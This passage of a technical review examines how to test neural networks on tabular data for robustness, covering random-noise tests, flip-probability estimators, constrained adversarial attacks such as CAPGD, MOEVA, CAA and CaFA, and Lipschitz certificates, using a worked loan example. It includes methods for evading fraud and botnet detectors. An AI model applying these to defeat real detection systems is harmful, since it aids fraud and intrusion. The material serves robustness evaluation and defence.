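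The tests add noise to each numerical feature with a standard deviation σ times the feature's own, then round the features that hold whole numbers. They leave categorical features unchanged, on the grounds that changing a person's gender, for example, completely alters the meaning of the row. They perturb each numerical value with probability p, which is set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. For classifiers, the error is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted class probabilities and the truth, scaled so that the worst possible prediction scores 1.

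A robustness curve plots θ, divided by the error without noise, against σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. To summarise each curve, Levene and Harris fit a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve common in studies of growth:

f(σ) = d + (a − d)·exp(−exp(−b(σ − c)))

Here d is the lower limit, a the upper limit, b the growth rate and c the noise level at which the curve is steepest. The "knee", the point of sharpest bend before c, marks the end of the slow initial rise. The table gives their results when every numerical value is perturbed (p = 1). The multiples at σ = 1 are calculated from their fitted curves.

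| Data | Rows | Inputs | Hidden layers | Error without noise | σ that doubles it | Multiple at σ = 1 | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer deaths | 31 | 1 | 64, 32 | 10.2 | 0.055 | 94 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination | 31 | 1 | 64, 32 | 12.8 | 0.073 | 52 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 30 | 32, 16 | 0.020 | 0.30 | 5.2 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | 237 | 28 | 16, 8 | 0.106 | above 1 | 1.9 | 0.28 |
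| Handwritten digits | 70,000 | 784 | 512, 256, 128 | 0.014 | 0.15 | 29 | 0.17 |

The heart disease network looks steady, as its error does not quite double even when the noise is as large as the natural spread of each feature. But 19 of its 28 inputs encode categories, which the test does not change. In the breast cancer data, all 30 inputs are continuous, so the test adds noise to all of them.

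Dividing by the error without noise also penalises accurate networks. At σ = 1 the breast cancer network's Brier score is 5.2 times its starting value, or about 0.105. The heart disease network's score is 0.106 even without noise. Somebody choosing by the multiples alone would prefer the heart disease network, although it makes larger errors at every noise level tested.

The robustness index in the last column is harder to defend. It rescales every fitted curve to run from 0 to 1, which removes a and d, and then measures over how much of the noise range each curve lies below the others. Because the rescaling also removes how much the error grows, the index ranks cancer deaths first, although the error there grows 94-fold, and heart disease fourth out of five. The upper limit of the cancer deaths curve is also an extrapolation, at 242 times the error without noise, while the error reaches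 only 94 times that level in the tested range. All the fits are very close (R² above 0.99), but a flexible S-curve will fit most smooth rising data, so a close fit is little evidence of where the curve would level off.

Levene and Harris recommend a practical limit on noise for each type of task. For the two regression tasks, where the network predicts a quantity, the limit is the σ that doubles the error. For the classification tasks, it is the σ at the knee. For heart disease at p = 1, the knee is at σ = 0.16, where the error is 18% above the error without noise. For breast cancer, the knee is at σ = 0, so the recommended limit would allow no noise. The doubling point seems more useful for that task.

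The two 31-row data sets deserve little weight, and Levene and Harris call them proofs of concept. They tested both networks on the training rows. A network with one input and hidden layers of 64 and 32 units has over 2,200 adjustable weights, so it can fit chance variation in 31 points. Its error without noise is therefore probably too low, which would make the multiples of that error too high. In the cancer data the only input is the calendar year from 1990 to 2020, and noise with a σ of about half a year doubles the error. The flu data are rates for 31 countries in 2020, so the input appears to be a country's place in the list, and it is hard to think of an everyday error that would shift that by a fraction.

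θ averages over rows before taking the percentile, so a large test set pushes it towards the average noisy error, and a few very fragile rows can have little effect on it. It also measures predicted probabilities, so it can rise without any decision changing.

### Why the nearest flip is a poor guide to ordinary errors

Scher and Trügler argue against skipping the sampling and using the flip distance as a general robustness score, which some earlier work proposed. They object that the distance describes only one direction, while random errors go in all directions. They call it the distance to the nearest counterfactual, the most similar input that gets a different decision. For this purpose, they treat counterfactuals and adversarial examples as interchangeable because both come from the same minimisation problem.

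A second, poorer loan applicant at (0.341, 0.2) has the same debt ratio as the first but an income only about $13,700 above average. Both have an L2 flip distance of 0.1. The richer applicant has one boundary nearby, the 0.3 limit on the debt ratio. The poorer one is also 0.1 away from the line where her debt ratio overtakes her income, so she can lose the loan by crossing either boundary. Noise of 0.05 per feature flips her decision in 3.8% of draws, against 2.3% for the richer applicant.

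The noise may also be larger in some directions than in others. Suppose the lender gets the richer applicant's debt ratio from a credit bureau without error, and only income is noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The decision then flips only if the noise lowers income by eight standard deviations, which practically never happens. If instead income is exact and the debt ratio has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the decision flips 16% of the time, although the flip distance is 0.1 in both cases.

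As a fix, Scher and Trügler consider computing how probable the nearest counterfactual is under the noise. This helps when the noise differs by direction but not when the boundary curves, because the calculation still uses only one point. They concede that curvature is not a problem for a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat. If the noise is also equal in every direction, the distance to the nearest counterfactual ranks rows correctly.

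Tests on real classifiers, with 10,000 random draws of noise per row, compared each row's distance to the nearest decision boundary with its flip probability, the chance that noise changes the prediction. One classifier was a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units, using the 32 continuous features of the Ionosphere data. The two measures ranked the test rows partly differently. The rankings agreed most at one noise level, which depends on the classifier, whereas the noise a user faces depends on the application. For rows far from any boundary, the flip probability was close to zero and extra distance hardly changed it.

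Their best example is a network that predicts whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria will fall below 10 km, from 10 weather variables. The weather archive supplies ten alternative reconstructions of every hour, so the authors could estimate the size and correlation of the errors separately for each row instead of assuming them. For many hours the prediction practically never flipped, and for no hour was a flip more likely than not. Few tables come with error estimates this good. (Even here, ten reconstructions can describe variation in at most nine independent directions, one fewer than the number of variables.)

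They checked their estimates by repeating the sampling 20 times and found correlations above 0.999 between runs. These correlations support the overall ranking but would not reveal an error in the smallest probabilities, because a row that flips once in a million draws and a row that never flips would both have an estimated probability of zero in nearly every run.

Scher and Trügler also say that sampling is bound to fail when there are many features, which seems too strong. Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on the number of features, so 18,400 draws give the same precision for 10 columns as for 1,000. Having many features does make it harder to specify realistic joint noise, and less likely that random draws will land in a small region where the decision flips.

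### Faster estimates and rare flips

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, replace most of the sampling with a formula. For a linear model with two classes and Gaussian noise, the probability that the decision stays the same is exactly

Φ(score / (σ · length of the gradient))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Their Taylor estimator applies this to a network by treating it as linear around the row. For the richer loan applicant it gives Φ(0.2 / (0.05 × 2)) = Φ(2), a flip probability of 2.3%, which is correct. For the poorer applicant it also gives 2.3%, although the true figure is 3.8%. The gradient at her position reflects only the boundary where debt ratio overtakes income, and the 0.3 limit comes from a hidden unit that is switched off there.

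A second version, the MMSE estimator, averages the scores and gradients over a few noisy copies before applying the formula, so it can capture some of the model's behavior further from the input. It needed about 5 copies, compared with about 10,000 for plain sampling. On 50 images, plain sampling took an hour and 41 minutes on an ordinary processor, while the MMSE estimator took 41 seconds. Han and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and the time saved matters less for tables. A loan network with 47 inputs and three small hidden layers can process 10,000 copies almost instantly, so there is little reason to accept the approximation.

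Rare flips are a better reason to go beyond plain sampling. Webb and colleagues estimate their probability with adaptive multilevel splitting. The tester draws noisy copies, keeps the lowest-scoring 10%, uses them to generate new copies under the same noise model, and repeats until the scores cross the threshold. Multiplying together the shares kept in each round and the share that crosses in the last gives the flip probability. For the loan applicant with noise of 0.02, six rounds that each keep 10% and a last round in which about 29% cross would give the probability of 3 in 10 million. The method takes thousands of evaluations instead of millions, and it would suit a lender who scores very many applicants.

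Hardly anyone has tried these methods on tabular data. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists 15 estimators of this general kind. Twelve are for image classification, one is for explanations of image classifiers, and one is for a system that generates images from text. The entry for the remaining estimator mentions regression and classification but doesn't name the data.

The benchmark that followed, *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also uses images. It compares 229 networks on seven data sets. In most cases, adversarial training (training on inputs that an attack has perturbed) improved resistance to random noise more than training methods designed for random noise did, though with some loss of clean accuracy. It would be useful to know whether this holds for tables, where the attacks used in training can produce impossible rows.

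### Dependent columns and categories

Adding independent noise to each column does not preserve the relations between columns. If a loan follows the instalment formula from the previous section, separate errors in the amount, rate and instalment would break the formula in practically every copy. Such rows could reach the model if a typist entered all three figures, but not if the lender's software computes the instalment.

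When some features are calculated from others, a test should add noise only to the original measurements and then recalculate the derived features. *An engineering-informed voting ensemble framework for rapid seismic risk screening* does this with building data. It adds noise to features such as the number of storeys and the year of construction, then recalculates their product. Noise of 1%, 5% and 10% of each feature's range left 91.8%, 86.2% and 84.5% of predictions unchanged. The model was a voting ensemble, but the same procedure works for any neural network.

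Recomputing derived features after adding noise can reveal flips that the simpler test misses. If the lender's software recomputes the loan applicant's debt ratio from her income, she loses the loan when her income falls by about $3,810, as in the previous section. With noise of $2,000 on her income alone, she loses it in about 2.8% of draws when the ratio is recomputed and practically never when it is held fixed.

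Prakash R and colleagues draw noise with the same correlations as the data. They compared it with independent noise for a feed-forward network on the Taiwanese data, measuring the average change in score across rows. The paper advises using this measure only to compare models. The average change was 0.499 with correlated noise and 0.426 with independent noise, so the network looked more stable under independent noise, which is less realistic. The data contain groups of strongly correlated columns, such as bills from successive months. Errors that shift these columns in the same direction presumably add up, while independent errors partly cancel.

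The size of the noise mattered more than its correlation. Shrinking the noise where data are dense lowered the network's score from 0.499 to 0.149. A linear model scored 0.422 under the original noise, so the choice between two defensible noise models changed the result far more than the choice between a network and a linear model.

Leaving categorical features out of the test can change which model looks more robust. When noise was added only to numerical features, the network's predictions changed slightly less than those of XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees. When sex, education and marital status could also change, the network became the least stable of the three models because it relied on those features more than the other two did.

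Prakash R and colleagues measure the distance between two categories by the difference in their average outcomes, so two education levels with similar default rates count as near neighbours. The test only allows combinations that occur in the training data, which is sensible. But similarity in repayment may be unrelated to how often a clerk confuses two categories. The distance measure also tends to select swaps that should matter little, so it probably understates the effect of real coding errors.

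### Missing values, rounding and entry errors

Gaussian noise represents only a small part of the errors that occur in tables. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) defines 35 types of errors and error indicators, grouped as missing, incorrect and redundant data. Even rounding error is not Gaussian. If the lender rounds debt ratios to the nearest percentage point, the error never exceeds half a point, or 0.05 in standardised units, which is too small to flip the applicant's decision. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation would flip it about 3 times in 10,000.

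Missing values can cause much larger changes, because the software has to replace them. If it uses the average, which is 0 on a standardised scale, the applicant keeps her loan when her debt ratio is missing but loses it when her income is missing, because the scorer then receives a debt ratio of 0.2 and an income of 0. Here the outcome depends on the filling rule as much as on the network, so a test should include the whole pipeline.

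*Data Language Models* (2026) removes up to 70% of the values at random from the test rows of 15 data sets. The ROC-AUC of XGBoost, with averages filled in for the missing values, fell from 0.924 to 0.642. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The paper presents its own model, which handles missing values internally, as far more resistant, but the model's developers made this comparison themselves. *MIRRAMS* (2025) studies the case where the pattern of missing values changes between training and use. Its baselines include an ordinary feed-forward network with zeros filled in for the missing values.

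Zhao and Welsch (2026), in *FlagGAM*, combine missing values with numerical noise on three data sets. Their model uses simple threshold rules and ignores any rule whose feature is missing. It lost less ROC-AUC on average than the linear, rule-based and tree models they compared it with, but the comparison included no neural networks. *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines* also included no neural networks. It added random and non-random errors to health records and found that logistic regression, support vector machines and gradient boosting became less accurate in every case. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) tests TabPFN, a pretrained network, under synthetic versions of common data faults.

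Most tools for simulating realistic data-entry errors come from research on data cleaning. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) uses an existing framework, REIN, to insert keyboard typos, open and disguised missing values, swapped cells and Gaussian noise into 10%, 20% or 30% of cells. *CURED* (2026) is a demonstrator that lets users model such errors and repair them. The 2025 paper evaluates programs that detect the errors, but a tester could run a classifier on the same corrupted rows and count how many predictions change. The tester would need to lower the error rates to measure robustness in ordinary use, since a table with 30% of its cells wrong is a stress test.

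When the classifier is a language model that reads the row as text, the tester should first count how many predictions flip across repeated runs without noise, because the flip rate under noise includes these flips. This baseline is normally zero for a feed-forward network, which gives the same output each time it reads the same row. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found that some language model answers changed when the same request was repeated. Writing the same values in another format, such as sentences or a Markdown table, changed 12–21% of each model's row classifications.

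## Searching for the worst feasible change

Random draws rarely land in a small region where the decision flips, so a tester concerned about the worst case has to search for it. An attack does this by solving an optimisation problem. Let f be the network, x the original row, y its correct class and ℓ the loss, a number that rises as the network's score for the correct class falls. The attack looks for the changed row x′ that solves

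maximise ℓ(f(x′), y) over feasible rows x′ whose distance or cost from x is at most ε

For the loan applicant, who deserves her loan, the loss can be minus her score, so the attack pushes her score down towards the lender's threshold. Some attacks instead look for the smallest change that flips the decision.

No practical attack is sure to find the maximum on a network of realistic size. If an attack finds a feasible flip, that flip sets an upper limit on the flip distance, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once on the changed row. A failed search sets no lower limit, because the attack may have missed a flip within the budget.

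### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) comes from image research, and Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, describe it as the foundation of the strongest current attacks. It repeats one step:

x(k+1) = Π( x(k) + α · sign(∇ℓ) )

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss at the current row x(k), α is the step size, and the sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive, negative or zero. The projection Π moves a row that has left the budget back to the nearest point inside it.

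Suppose PGD starts from the loan applicant at (0.6, 0.2), with an L∞ budget of 0.15 and steps of 0.05. The gradient of the loss is 0 for income and 2 for the debt ratio, so the first step raises only the debt ratio, to 0.25, and her score falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The second step raises the debt ratio to 0.3 and lowers the score to 0, and she loses the loan after a total change of 0.1, which is her true flip distance.

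Now suppose the debt ratio is fixed and the attack can change only her income, by up to 0.5, or $20,000. A flip exists, because she loses the loan if her income falls by $16,000. But the gradient for income is zero at her current row, so every step leaves the row unchanged, and PGD would find no flip even after a thousand steps.

Starting the attack from a random income within the budget can help. The attack then has a 30% chance of starting below 0.4, where the score depends on income and following the gradient leads to the flip. With ten random starts, it would miss the flip only about 3% of the time.

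On real tables, PGD has a more basic problem, which is that its changes can break domain constraints. Simonetto and colleagues ran it in 2021 on a network that detects botnets (groups of hijacked computers) from traffic records. PGD flipped the decision on every botnet record they attacked, but none of the changed records satisfied the constraints. They then added a solver, a program that looks for a nearby record that satisfies all the constraints. The solver made every record feasible, but the network then classified all of them correctly again.

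### LowProFool

LowProFool also follows gradients, but minimises the importance-weighted size of the change along with the loss for the target class. Ballet and colleagues compared it with DeepFool, an image attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary. LowProFool succeeded less often, but its changes were less perceptible by the paper's own measures. One would expect this when the shortest route to the boundary runs through an important feature, since DeepFool takes that route while LowProFool penalises changes to that feature.

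LowProFool's advantage disappears under plain measures such as distance and number of altered features. In tests by He and colleagues, it was the most conspicuous of the three attacks with no fixed budget, the others being DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack. The results presumably disagree because the measures differ. LowProFool can change an unimportant feature a lot while adding little to the weighted distance, but a plain distance counts the whole change.

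Weighting also doesn't help a gradient-based search cross regions where the model's output is flat. With the importances assumed earlier, 0.5 for the debt ratio and 0.1 for income, the smallest change that flips the applicant's decision is the fall in income, with a weighted length of 0.04. LowProFool would instead find the debt-ratio change, with a weighted length of 0.05, because the gradient for income is zero all the way from the applicant's income to the point where the decision flips.

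### Building the rules into the search

The 2021 paper gives two ways to make an attack respect domain constraints during the search instead of afterwards. Both turn each rule into a penalty that is zero when the row obeys the rule and grows as the row moves away from obeying it:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a = b | \|a − b\| |
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| Rule 1 and rule 2 | sum of the two penalties |
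| Rule 1 or rule 2 | smaller of the two penalties |

In the LCLD lending data, for example, a loan must run for 36 or 60 months. The 41-month loan from earlier satisfies the instalment formula but breaks this rule, with a penalty of min(|41 − 36|, |41 − 60|) = 5.

The first method, constrained PGD (CPGD), subtracts the penalties from the loss and follows the gradient of the result. The second, MOEVA, is a genetic search that needs only the network's scores, so it also works on models without gradients. It starts with a population of identical copies of the original row, which already obeys the rules. In each generation, it creates new rows by combining stretches of features from two parent rows and randomly altering some of the changeable features.

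MOEVA then evaluates every row on three objectives, all to be minimized: the network's score for the original class, the distance from the original row, and the total penalty. It first keeps the rows that no other row beats on one objective without doing worse on another. A random alteration can move the loan applicant's income across the flat stretch, and MOEVA keeps the resulting row because its score for the original class is lower than that of any unaltered copy.

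Simonetto and colleagues compared the methods on 4,000 loans and 389 botnet records. The table shows the share of original rows for which each attack found a changed row that obeyed the rules within the budget, one that flipped the decision, and one that did both:

| Data | Attack | Obeys the rules | Flips the decision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% |
| Loans | PGD, then solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% |
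| Loans | CPGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| Loans | MOEVA | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% |
| Botnet | PGD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Botnet | PGD, then solver | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Botnet | CPGD | 0% | 17.57% | 0% |
| Botnet | MOEVA | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A tester who used only CPGD would conclude that the botnet detector withstands every feasible attack, even though MOEVA could fool it on every record. The paper attributes CPGD's failure to the 360 rules in the botnet data, because each rule adds a penalty with its own gradient, and these gradients can point in opposite directions.

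### CAPGD

Because CPGD performed poorly, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy redesigned it as CAPGD in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. CAPGD keeps CPGD's penalties and makes four main changes.

After each step, it repairs rules of the form "this feature equals that expression" by recalculating the feature. Suppose an attack on the $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months lowers the amount to $9,500 and the instalment to $320. The repair sets the instalment to $315.54, the value the formula gives. Penalties alone would make the two sides of the rule close but not exactly equal.

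The attack adapts its step size to its progress. The step size starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, the attack halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps improved the objective, or if the best value has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not halved there. CPGD instead shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule.

CAPGD also runs twice, once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget. Finally, each move includes a share of the previous one (momentum), so a search that is already moving can cross a short flat stretch. Momentum would not help with the loan applicant's income, because a search that starts on the flat stretch has no previous move to continue.

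To measure what each component contributes, the authors removed them one at a time. These are the robust accuracies in per cent, averaged here over the paper's five networks, so a lower number means a stronger attack:

| Version of CAPGD | Phishing | Loans | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 34.3 | 18.3 | 47.3 |
| No repair during the search | 34.3 | 30.3 | 47.3 |
| No start from the original row | 37.2 | 27.5 | 53.2 |
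| No random start | 37.4 | 22.8 | 51.2 |
| No adaptive step size | 47.9 | 23.2 | 63.3 |

The adaptive step matters most on the phishing and intensive care data. Repair matters only on the loan data, presumably because the instalment formula is an exact equality, while most of the phishing rules are inequalities or if-then statements. The attack was not tested without momentum.

### CAA and its results

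CAPGD is fast and MOEVA is thorough, so the same paper combines them as the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA). CAA runs CAPGD on every row, then MOEVA on the rows that CAPGD failed to flip. The two are complementary. Across all experiments, CAPGD flipped 477 rows that neither MOEVA nor an older graph search called BF* could flip, and MOEVA flipped 953 that neither CAPGD nor BF* could.

The tests cover four data sets: 11,430 web addresses (some used for phishing), 1.2 million loans, 198,128 records of network traffic, and 91,713 patients in intensive care. On each, Simonetto and colleagues attacked five kinds of network with an L2 budget of 0.5. They attacked only rows from the critical class, meaning phishing addresses, rejected loans, botnet traffic and patients who died. The table averages their figures over the five networks:

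| Data | Accuracy without attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | Seconds: CAPGD | Seconds: MOEVA | Seconds: CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 93.4% | 34.3% | 34.8% | 27.6% | 3 | 95 | 44 |
| Loans | 67.7% | 18.3% | 18.4% | 12.9% | 3 | 70 | 37 |
| Botnet | 95.9% | 95.9% | 65.1% | 65.1% | 6 | 113 | 128 |
| Intensive care | 76.5% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 45.2% | 3 | 61 | 45 |

CAA's largest gain over CAPGD alone was 96.1 percentage points, on a botnet detector whose accuracy MOEVA reduced from 96.1% to zero. Its largest gain over MOEVA alone was 21.7 points, on a network for loan data. CAA was up to five times faster than MOEVA, but 8–16% slower on the botnet data, where its CAPGD stage found no adversarial examples. BF* beat CAA by 0.6 points in one of the 20 combinations of network and data set.

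The older gradient attacks did much worse. LowProFool was allowed 20,000 iterations per row, compared with ten for CAPGD, but reduced accuracy in only one of the 20 combinations, from 69.5% to 69.2%. CAA cut the same network's accuracy to 7.9%. A bank that tested this network only with LowProFool could have greatly overestimated its robustness.

The botnet results show how rules can block a gradient attack without making the network robust. The rules include two equations that each link 90 features, 34 limits on bytes per packet, and 324 inequalities between statistics such as minimum and maximum. Removing any one group did not help CAPGD. With only the byte limits in place, CAPGD reduced one network's accuracy from 95.1% to zero. The network had not changed, so its score under the full set of rules reflected the difficulty of the search.

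CAA misses flips too, and its own figures prove it. Simonetto and colleagues repeated the tests with other budgets, and on the loans the network called STG scored as follows:

| L2 budget | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy under CAA | 59.5% | 53.6% | 38.5% | 48.9% |

A budget of 5 allows every change that a budget of 1 allows, so true robust accuracy cannot be higher at 5 than at 1. CAA therefore failed to find existing label-flipping changes for at least 10.4% of the rows at the larger budget. According to the paper, large budgets can produce invalid rows when the bounds on single features conflict with the rules between features. On the botnet data, a longer MOEVA run also broke networks that had seemed at least partly robust.

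Adversarial training on rows perturbed by ordinary PGD raised one phishing detector's robust accuracy from 8.9% to 56.7% and one loan network's from zero to 63.0%. Another loan network improved only from 2.4% to 10.4%.

The results for some of the retrained networks are hard to interpret because both clean and robust accuracy cover only the critical class. A network that rejected every loan would score 100%, with or without an attack, and one that approved every loan would score zero. After adversarial training, TabNet had a clean accuracy of zero on the loans, so it presumably approved nearly everybody. After adversarial training combined with synthetic data, three of the five intensive care networks scored 100% under attack. They could be perfectly robust or could be predicting death for every patient, and their accuracy on the patients who survived would show which.

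### How category changes count in CAA

The paper uses the L2 norm because it suits both numerical and categorical features. It one-hot encodes the categories and checks the distance on the encoded row. Without further scaling, changing one category moves the row an L2 distance of √2, nearly three times the budget of 0.5. Even changing a yes/no feature from 0 to 1 moves it a distance of 1, twice the budget.

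If the check works as written, no attack in the main experiments could change any category or yes/no feature, and every flip came from other numerical features. This is uncertain because the paper does not say how it scales a change of category. Standardising the columns would only make such changes larger. A single change of category would pass the check only if the scaling shrank the one-hot columns to about a third of their size.

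The same budget allows large changes to numerical features. The 2021 framework assumes these are scaled from 0 to 1, so an attack can move one feature by half its range. For the income column, which runs from $0 to $2 million, that would be $1 million. A robust accuracy of 12.9% on the loans may therefore measure robustness to large changes in a few numbers but not to a switch from renting to owning. At the largest budget in the paper, 5, an attack can change the category of up to twelve features at once.

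### CaFA

CPGD, CAPGD and MOEVA all need someone to write down the rules. CaFA, built by Ben-Tov and colleagues, finds them in the data. It first mines denial constraints, each of which lists conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of rows. For example, a constraint might forbid a smaller loan from having a larger instalment than another loan at the same rate and term. If the data contain a $9,500 loan at 1% over 36 months with an instalment of $315.54, a $10,000 loan on the same terms with an instalment of $300 violates the constraint. CaFA could detect this without the instalment formula.

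Each constraint compares the changed row with every row in the training data, so the number of checks grows quickly. To limit it, CaFA keeps only the highest-ranked constraints and comparison rows. It also allows a constraint to have exceptions in up to 1% of the training data, so that one mistyped record doesn't eliminate a useful constraint.

The second stage is TabPGD, a version of PGD that scales its steps to each feature's range and rounds whole-number features. For categorical features, it sums the gradients over all steps so far and switches to the category with the largest total, which keeps the encoding valid. An extension reduces the number of altered features by running TabPGD repeatedly and freezing the feature that contributes least each time.

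In the last stage, a solver adjusts the row until it obeys the mined constraints. The solver may change up to half the features, and a binary search looks for the smallest number that works. Solver repair failed in the 2021 tests, where the repaired rows no longer fooled the network. Ben-Tov and colleagues report that it works better after TabPGD, because the rows break fewer constraints and need less repair.

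The CaFA experiments used phishing, bank marketing and income data, with an ordinary feed-forward network and TabNet for each. The budget allowed each ordered feature to move by up to one thirtieth of its range. This limit does not apply to categorical features, so changing a category only adds to the number of altered features. CAA's budget, read literally, rules out every such change. Robust accuracies from the two attacks are therefore not comparable, even on the same network.

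The paper also challenges an earlier conclusion that domain constraints make models robust. The constraints had seemed protective because the earlier work used weak attacks. Under one type of mined constraint, those attacks succeeded on at most 60.0% of rows, while TabPGD succeeded on 87.6%.

Mined constraints add a second kind of error, because they can miss a real rule and let impossible rows through. A flip gives an upper bound on the flip distance only if the changed row could really exist. The paper measures the constraints' completeness, which is the share of genuine test rows that obey them, and their soundness, which is the share of deliberately invalid rows that they catch. Low soundness makes a network look more fragile than it is, while low completeness can hide real flips. Handwritten rules carry the same risk, though few papers measure it. The intensive care data in the CAA paper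 have 186 features but only 30 rules, which are unlikely to exclude every physically impossible patient record.

### Universal Greedy

The Universal Greedy attack from Kireev and colleagues works with costs and needs no gradients. It treats every feasible row as a point on a graph and connects two rows if they differ in exactly one feature. From the current row, it looks at all the neighbours within the budget and moves to the one with the highest value of

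(gain in the network's score for the class the attacker wants) / (cost of the change)

The search repeats this until the decision flips or no affordable neighbour remains. Numerical features have to take values on a grid, such as incomes in steps of $4,000.

This handles the flat stretch in the loan example. With the debt ratio fixed and each dollar of lost income weighted equally, a fall of $4,000 or $8,000 leaves the applicant's score unchanged. A fall of $12,000 lowers the score by 0.0083 per thousand dollars, $16,000 by 0.0125 and $20,000 by 0.01. The attack picks $16,000, which is the smallest fall that flips the decision. On a coarser grid with steps of $12,000, the first flip is at $24,000, so a search with a budget of $20,000 would not find one.

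A greedy attack can miss the cheapest change that flips a model's decision. Kireev and colleagues measured the excess cost by comparing one such attack, Universal Greedy, with uniform-cost search, which examines rows in order of cost until one flips the decision and so always finds the cheapest flip on the grid. They used payment data in which a fraudster can change the device for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the type of card for $20. On TabNet, the flips found by Universal Greedy cost 1.03 times the minimum on average. Across TabNet, logistic regression and boosted decision trees, the average was 1.80 times the minimum and the median was 1. In some cases the cost was more than 100 times the minimum.

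With these prices, an overhead above 100 can arise only when the attack buys a card although a new device or email domain would have been enough. Suppose a detector flags payments with a fraud score above 0.5, and a payment scores 0.501. A new device costs 10 cents and lowers the score to 0.499, a gain of 0.02 per dollar. A new card costs $20 and lowers it to 0.05, a gain of about 0.023 per dollar. Universal Greedy buys the card because its gain per dollar is higher, even though the device would have been enough to avoid the flag.

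These outliers can distort measured flip distances. With a budget of $20, a tester would correctly count this payment as flipped but would put its flip distance at 200 times the true value. With a budget of $10, the card costs too much to change, so the attack finds the cheap flip. The average of 1.03 also comes from a problem with only three changeable features, where uniform-cost search is practical. The attack may not come as close with the 28 changeable features in the paper's home-loan data.

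Kireev and colleagues also tried keeping the best 10 or 100 candidate rows at each step instead of one. Success rates changed by no more than a percentage point, so the extra search was not worth the time. Against TabNet, Universal Greedy succeeded more often and at lower cost than a version of PGD they adapted to their cost model, even when PGD ran for 1,000 steps. They chose features that do not depend on each other, so this comparison does not cover rules like the instalment formula.

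### What the attacker knows

An attack also makes an assumption about access. An earlier version of the CAA work, by Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, sets out five levels:

| Access to the model | Access to data |
|---|---|
| Full, including weights and gradients | All the training data |
| Queries only | All the training data |
| None | All the training data |
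| None | Part of the training data |
| None | Other data from the same source |

Each level has two versions, depending on whether the attacker knows the domain constraints, so there are ten scenarios.

Giving the search full access to the network comes closest to measuring the network itself, because it doesn't limit what the search can use. PGD, LowProFool, CAPGD and CaFA all need full access. This setting suits a lender that tests its own model or fears that an employee might leak it.

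When an attacker can only query the system, the result also depends on how many queries they can make and what the system returns. In the CAA paper, MOEVA ran for 100 generations with 100 new rows in each, or about 10,000 queries per original row. A lender would surely notice 10,000 applications from one person. MOEVA and Universal Greedy also use the network's score to guide their search, and a lender that returns only "granted" or "refused" gives them almost no guidance. The low robust accuracies under MOEVA are therefore evidence that flips exist, but they do not show that an outsider could find them.

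In a transfer attack, an attacker with no access to the model trains a substitute, attacks it, and tries the resulting rows on the real system. This measures how far the two models share weaknesses. A substitute for the loan scorer might learn that the lender refuses applicants with debt ratios of 0.3 or more, but miss the comparison with income. The attacker would then find the change in debt ratio that flips the real scorer's decision, but not the change in income that also flips it. A failed transfer attack is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness than a failed direct attack.

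Attackers who don't know the domain constraints will often submit impossible rows, which the system can reject. Testing against them therefore measures the protection from the rule checks rather than from the network. In the 2021 tests, PGD produced no feasible botnet records, so the system would look completely safe against an attacker who used it. The system would lose that protection once the attacker learned the rules, and some of them, such as the limit of 1,500 bytes per packet, are widely known.

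More access to a model does not guarantee a stronger attack. On the botnet data, CAPGD had full access to TabNet and left its accuracy at 96.1%, while MOEVA used only the model's scores and reduced its accuracy to zero. An attacker with full access could also run MOEVA, so the accuracy to report for full access is zero.

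## Proven bounds on how far the output can move

An attack gives an upper bound on the flip distance, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If a tester proves that no change smaller than 0.05 flips the loan applicant's decision, and an attack flips it with a change of 0.1, the applicant's flip distance is between 0.05 and 0.1. Over a test set, the true robust accuracy lies between the share of rows that are both correctly classified and certified and the accuracy under attack, but only if both figures use the same norm, budget and rules for feasible rows.

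### Dividing the margin by the steepest slope

The Lipschitz constant L of a score f is the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of rows. If a score lies a margin m above the threshold, a change must have a size of at least m / L to flip the decision. As *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains, L is the greatest length that the gradient reaches anywhere. For L2 distances, that means the gradient's L2 length, and for L∞ distances its L1 length.

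The loan scorer's gradient is steepest where both hidden units are active, at 0 for income and −2 for the debt ratio, so L = 2 under either norm. The applicant's margin is 0.2, so the bound certifies a distance of 0.2 / 2 = 0.1, which is exactly her flip distance. The poorer applicant from the noise tests, at (0.341, 0.2), has a margin of 0.141, which certifies only 0.07, although her L2 flip distance is 0.1. Her bound is lower because it uses the steepest slope all the way to the boundary, while her score falls more gently.

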